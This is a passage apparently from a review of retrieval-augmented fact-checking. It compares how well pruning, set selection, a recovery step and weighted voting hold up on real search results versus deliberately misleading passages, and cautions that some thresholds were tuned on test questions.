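The gains were larger on passages written to mislead than on real search results. With real search results, pruning and set selection improved answers by about 2 to 4 points over the closest alternatives. With misleading passages, the Sieve's recovery step gained about 60 points, and weighted voting gained up to 23 over equal votes. Simulated tests leave more room for improvement because they put a distractor in most of the relevant sets, and it is often the only problem. Developers will probably see gains closer to the smaller figures.

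The thresholds need similar caution. Song and colleagues chose theirs using the test questions, and the biomedical source router had the same weakness. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues show that settings learnt on the wrong data can work poorly, which is a risk in fact-checking because its subjects change with the news. Set selection and Rank1's "true" or "false" judgements avoid that problem because they use no threshold, but neither has been tested on fact-checking verdicts.
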